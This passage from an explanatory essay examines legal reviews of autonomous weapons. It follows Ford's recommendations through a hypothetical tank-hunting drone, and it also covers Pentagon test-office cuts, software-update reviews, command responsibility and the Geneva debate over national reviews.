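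The United States has since reduced its capacity to oversee such tests. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation monitors trials of weapons under realistic conditions, independently of the programmes that develop them. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum of 27 May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions in the office, and argued that these slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

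According to DefenseScoop, the memorandum cut the test office from 82 civilian and 12 military staff to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, a reduction of just over half. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a news report that the test office's budget would fall by 80 per cent. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could get weapons to troops faster but might remove independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

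A government watchdog has already linked the staff cuts to problems with weapons in service. It found that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability, Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon was also ending its public reports on weapons testing. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes.

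These findings concern weapons in general, and the test office does not carry out legal reviews. But the cuts make Ford's concern more pressing, because independent testers are especially valuable when a developer's own test images may have the same gaps as its training images. A lawyer has reason to recommend against using a weapon in fog only if someone has documented that it performs badly there. American reviewers can presumably still obtain unpublished results, so the end of public reporting may matter more to foreign governments that buy the weapons and have to review them themselves.

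## What should reviewers examine, when, and is a national review enough?

Ford's 2017 article ends its discussion of weapon reviews with about half a page of best practices. He had recommended some of them, in less detail, on a panel in Geneva in 2016. He spoke there for just under eight minutes and spent three more on replies, according to the speaker log in the United Nations' *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016). Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, notes that Ford's advice included questions to ask about autonomy and testing.

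### Ford's list, applied to a drone

Ford recommends that either a team from several disciplines or lawyers with enough technical expertise to understand the tests should review autonomous weapons. Suppose an army wants a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them without a person's approval. A lawyer without technical expertise may accept a high test score without asking which vehicles and weather conditions the tests included. A mixed team seems safer, since even a lawyer who is good at statistics may not know how dust affects an infrared camera.

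Ford wants every review to state the circumstances in which the weapon is approved for use. For the drone, the statement might limit it to attacks on tanks in open desert, by day, on flights of up to two hours. Without such a statement, a commander elsewhere may learn only that the drone passed its review, and send it over a town. Neil Davison of the ICRC, in a 2017 UNODA collection, says a weapon's lawfulness depends on whether forces can use it lawfully in all the circumstances in which they intend and expect to use it. By this standard, if the army plans to use the drone in the desert but expects the fighting to move into towns, the reviewers should examine its use in towns as well.

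The review should then set out which tasks are assigned to people and which to the system. Ford discusses Aegis, a ship's combat system that can leave the decision to fire to an operator but selects the targets and supplies all the data behind that decision. He asks whether such an operator adds anything or is "just pressing a button". According to its manual, the drone might let an operator cancel any attack, but that gives very little protection if the operator sees only a box labelled "tank" and has four seconds to respond. The reviewers need to know what the operator will see and how long they will have to act on it.

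People can also misunderstand what a machine is doing. Ford cites a Defense Science Board report on aviation accidents in the 1990s in which crews tried to continue a landing approach while the flight computer was aborting it. Reviewers of the drone could check whether operators in trials correctly predict what it will do next.

Ford would ideally hold reviews at three points:

- **When the project moves from research to development.** Engineers can still change the sensors cheaply, and the army has not yet spent so much that it is reluctant to stop.
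- **Before forces receive the weapon.** By then, reviewers can examine test results for the finished system.
- **Periodically afterwards.** Reviewers can compare the drone's record in the field with what the tests led them to expect.

The periodic reviews depend on what Ford calls a feedback loop, which carries information from the developer to the reviewer to the user and back. If soldiers notice that the drone keeps following water tankers, the developer and the reviewer need to hear about it. Someone has to record these cases, including those where an operator stepped in and nothing was hit.

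Finally, Ford asks whether all sister systems have had exactly the same training, and whether the weapon learns in the field. Suppose ten drones leave the factory with identical software and each keeps learning in the field. After a month the army has ten different weapons, none quite the same as the one tested. The army could avoid this by freezing the software during missions, collecting the data, retraining one version centrally and testing it before sending it to all ten. The drones would then adapt more slowly, but the reviewers would know which software they had approved.

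### When does an update need a new review?

In their Lieber Institute article, McKee and Colclough, the two Army lawyers, describe a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the attackers' sensors stop recognising them. The obvious response is to update the software. They note that forces may need to do this in hours rather than weeks, and that both sides in Ukraine are already copying and countering each other's innovations very quickly.

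Suppose the enemy does this to the drone in an area with 20 tanks, all covered in tyres, and 400 civilian vehicles, including 40 lorries carrying tyres or scrap. The old software recognises 30 per cent of the disguised tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 400 for a tank. After retraining, it recognises 90 per cent of the tanks but mistakes 10 per cent of the loaded lorries for tanks, while its error rate for the other civilian vehicles stays the same. It now finds 18 tanks instead of 6, but mistakes about 5 civilian vehicles for tanks instead of 1.

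If the engineers tested the update only on pictures of disguised tanks, they would see the improvement but miss the new danger. They need to repeat the original tests and add civilian vehicles that resemble the new disguise.

Under the Army's rule, the updated drone counts as a new weapon if its intended use or anticipated effects have substantially changed. The update has changed which vehicles the drone is likely to hit. That is better counted as a change in its anticipated effects, because the main reason to review the drone's software is to check what it is likely to hit. On a narrower reading, the Army would not need a new review, because the drone is still intended to attack tanks in the desert and its warhead does the same damage as before.

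An update that adds a new type of target or a new kind of terrain clearly needs a lawyer, but a correction to the battery gauge does not, provided that engineers confirm it has not changed the targeting software. Retraining falls in between, and reviewers could set limits for it in the original review. For instance, they might allow updates as long as the drone mistakes no more than one civilian vehicle in 200 for a tank. The tyre update would go back to the reviewers because its error rate, about one in 80, would exceed that limit.

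Directive 3000.09 addresses part of this problem by requiring review in two stages. Ford cites the 2012 version as an example, and the 2023 version keeps both stages. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must also confirm that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review by the first decision and a full one by the second. Weapons that defend a ship or base under an operator's supervision can be exempt from this senior approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approval requirement for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

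The directive also requires new testing when a system changes, including through machine learning. The 2023 version calls for another senior review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Tyres on tanks are an enemy countermeasure, so the drone's update might qualify, depending on what counts as substantial. Ford's periodic reviews go further, because a poor record in the field could prompt one even if nobody had changed the weapon. McKee and Colclough still treated the directive as current in their November 2025 Lieber Institute article.

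### Reviews close to the fighting

McKee and Colclough think the Army's central review office is a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with innovation at the front. They suggest three changes for the Army to consider:

1. Legal advisers in combat units would carry out preliminary reviews, and final approval would move up the legal chain as the weapon matured. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could draft a review while soldiers were still experimenting with the weapon.
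2. Commanders and lawyers in a theatre of war would handle certain categories of review. The central office might approve a base system and let the theatre review later modifications. The Army would also define more strictly what counts as a substantial modification, including when retraining on new enemy tactics needs a new review.
3. A streamlined board in the central office would set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to screen and rank them.

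Approving the base system centrally and letting the theatre approve modifications fits Ford's list best, as long as the central reviewers specify which changes the theatre may approve. Leaving more to a brigade's lawyer is riskier, because that lawyer works alongside the people who want the update and is unlikely to have a team of engineers to consult. McKee and Colclough keep final approval at a higher level, but they also want to delegate more of it during combat operations.

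Testing may cause more of the delay than lawyers do. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent would take 299 trials without a failure, or 15 days at 20 field trials a day. Moving the lawyer closer to the front would not shorten this. Engineers could rerun stored images in minutes and use simulation for some of the remaining tests, but they would have few stored images of a new disguise. Until they have better evidence, the army could use the updated software to point out possible tanks and have a person approve each attack. This is slower than full autonomy but much faster than waiting two weeks.

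### What the commander has to be told

Test results are of little use if only the reviewers see them. Ford argues that these results affect whether a commander is criminally responsible when an autonomous weapon kills civilians.

One possible basis is command responsibility, under which superiors answer for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's Čelebići case, this requires that the superior had control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures within their power. The tribunal's appeal judges said a commander could have "reason to know" after hearing that some soldiers are violent or have been drinking before a mission. Ford thinks a commander who learns that a weapon cannot reliably distinguish its targets also has reason to know.

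In the Blaškić case, the tribunal held that awareness of a small risk is not enough for criminal responsibility. A note that the drone occasionally makes mistakes would therefore not make its commander a criminal, but a warning that it regularly attacks loaded lorries would be much more serious.

The doctrine fits machines badly, however. It assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and Ford's attempts to treat a weapon as a subordinate are not very persuasive. He relies on a dictionary definition that includes things, and on cases in which prosecutors had to identify only the unit that committed the crimes, but a unit is still made up of people. Ford later accepts that a machine is not a subordinate under the Geneva Conventions or their Protocols. He also says that a weapon autonomous enough to disobey would break the relationship on which the doctrine depends. According to *Laws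 for LAWS* (Acheson 2016), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch made a related objection in Geneva, that a commander can hardly be liable for failing to punish a machine that nobody can punish.

The commander's own decision to launch the weapon is simpler to assess. Ford writes that, without intent, direct criminal responsibility requires gross negligence, meaning conduct "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards". Suppose the commander has read that the drone confuses lorries with tanks and is approved only for open desert, but sends it over a busy road anyway. A prosecutor could cite the warning as evidence of gross negligence. Some crimes may require more than gross negligence, since the International Criminal Court's statute criminalises "intentionally" directing attacks against civilians. Ford adds that planners who agree to use a weapon in an environment where they know it cannot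 distinguish civilians could arguably be jointly responsible.

A commander who never received the warning has a much better defence, unless the ignorance was a serious failure. That gives an army a bad incentive to withhold test results from commanders. Withholding them would not necessarily protect the state, because Ford argues that a state may be responsible for what its autonomous weapons do even when nobody anticipated it. The commander needs a short document for the drone that lists the approved circumstances, the known errors and the software version they apply to. The army has to replace this document after each update.

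### The case against relying on national reviews

Everything on Ford's list depends on governments examining their own weapons honestly. Many governments accepted this at the 2016 meeting. *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), by Ford and Chris Jenks in Just Security, lists 14 states that endorsed reviews as critical to the lawful use of autonomous weapons: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Russia, Sierra Leone, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Among the states that addressed the subject, it names only China and India as exceptions.

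Wareham records more disagreement. China saw some value in reviews but criticised them as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms". Brazil agreed, and doubted whether Additional Protocol I, which seems to be about human actions, was relevant to machines. Zambia wanted to keep a ban as an option because reviews were not enough. India pointed out that some states conduct no reviews, and asked those that do how often they had rejected a weapon at each stage.

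Some states that supported reviews wanted other safeguards too. Poland and Sierra Leone are both on Ford and Jenks's list, but Poland said a human should always be involved in targeting, and Sierra Leone opposed deploying the weapons without absolute certainty that they would be reliable enough to comply with international law. Britain came closer to treating review as sufficient. It saw no need for a pre-emptive ban as long as states made sure a weapon could be used lawfully before approving it.

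Campaigners accepted that reviews were useful but did not want them to replace new law. Human Rights Watch (2015) had told an earlier meeting that a mandate limited to transparency and legal reviews "would not be sufficient", though both could be part of a broader one. Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit group named after the treaty article, noted that only six states had given even a short outline of their procedures in the Geneva discussions. The group called wider and better reviews "welcome and necessary" in the paper's introduction, but it also reported doubts about whether they were the best focus.

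Acheson lists the objections that speakers raised at a 2016 side event. Most countries conduct no reviews, and those that do follow different procedures without international oversight. They also lack a common definition of weapons, means and methods of warfare. Reviews leave out ethics and the possibility that autonomous weapons will make states more willing to use force. A review also cannot guarantee that a system will behave the same way in all circumstances.

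Supporters of reviews have mostly responded by proposing that states share their methods. In its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), the U.S. government suggested discussing reviews in order to agree on best practices by 2016. In 2016, the Netherlands proposed a guide that would include meaningful human control. Germany circulated a paper on its review procedure, and Belgium presented its own. SIPRI returned to the subject at an event in April 2018, where participants discussed legal and technical best practices together, according to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018).

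Sharing methods would help with some of these objections. A state with no procedure could copy one, and two states reviewing the same imported drone could at least ask the same questions. Ford's insistence on approved circumstances of use partly answers the worry about unpredictability, since a review need not guarantee the drone's behaviour everywhere if the army uses it only where the tests apply. But shared methods would not let outsiders check a verdict, so a government that wants a weapon badly enough could follow the agreed steps and still approve it on poor evidence.

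Answering India's question would be a modest start. A state could publish how many weapons it had rejected, restricted or sent back for changes without revealing how any of them worked. Rejections alone would be hard to interpret, because a government that never rejects a weapon may have weak reviewers, or developers who consult the lawyers early and drop bad designs. The numbers of restrictions and redesigns would help distinguish between these two explanations.

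None of the improvements Ford lists would meet the objections about ethics and the use of force, because reviewers apply existing law. If states decide that a machine should never choose to kill a person, however accurate it is, they will have to agree on a new rule. Each country would still need reviews to decide whether a particular drone broke that rule.

The Geneva talks have kept both possibilities open. A formal group of experts replaced the informal meetings in 2017. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted 11 guiding principles, one of which closely follows the wording of Article 36. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without deciding its legal form. The 2019 principles are not binding, and they give no outside body the power to inspect a state's reviews.
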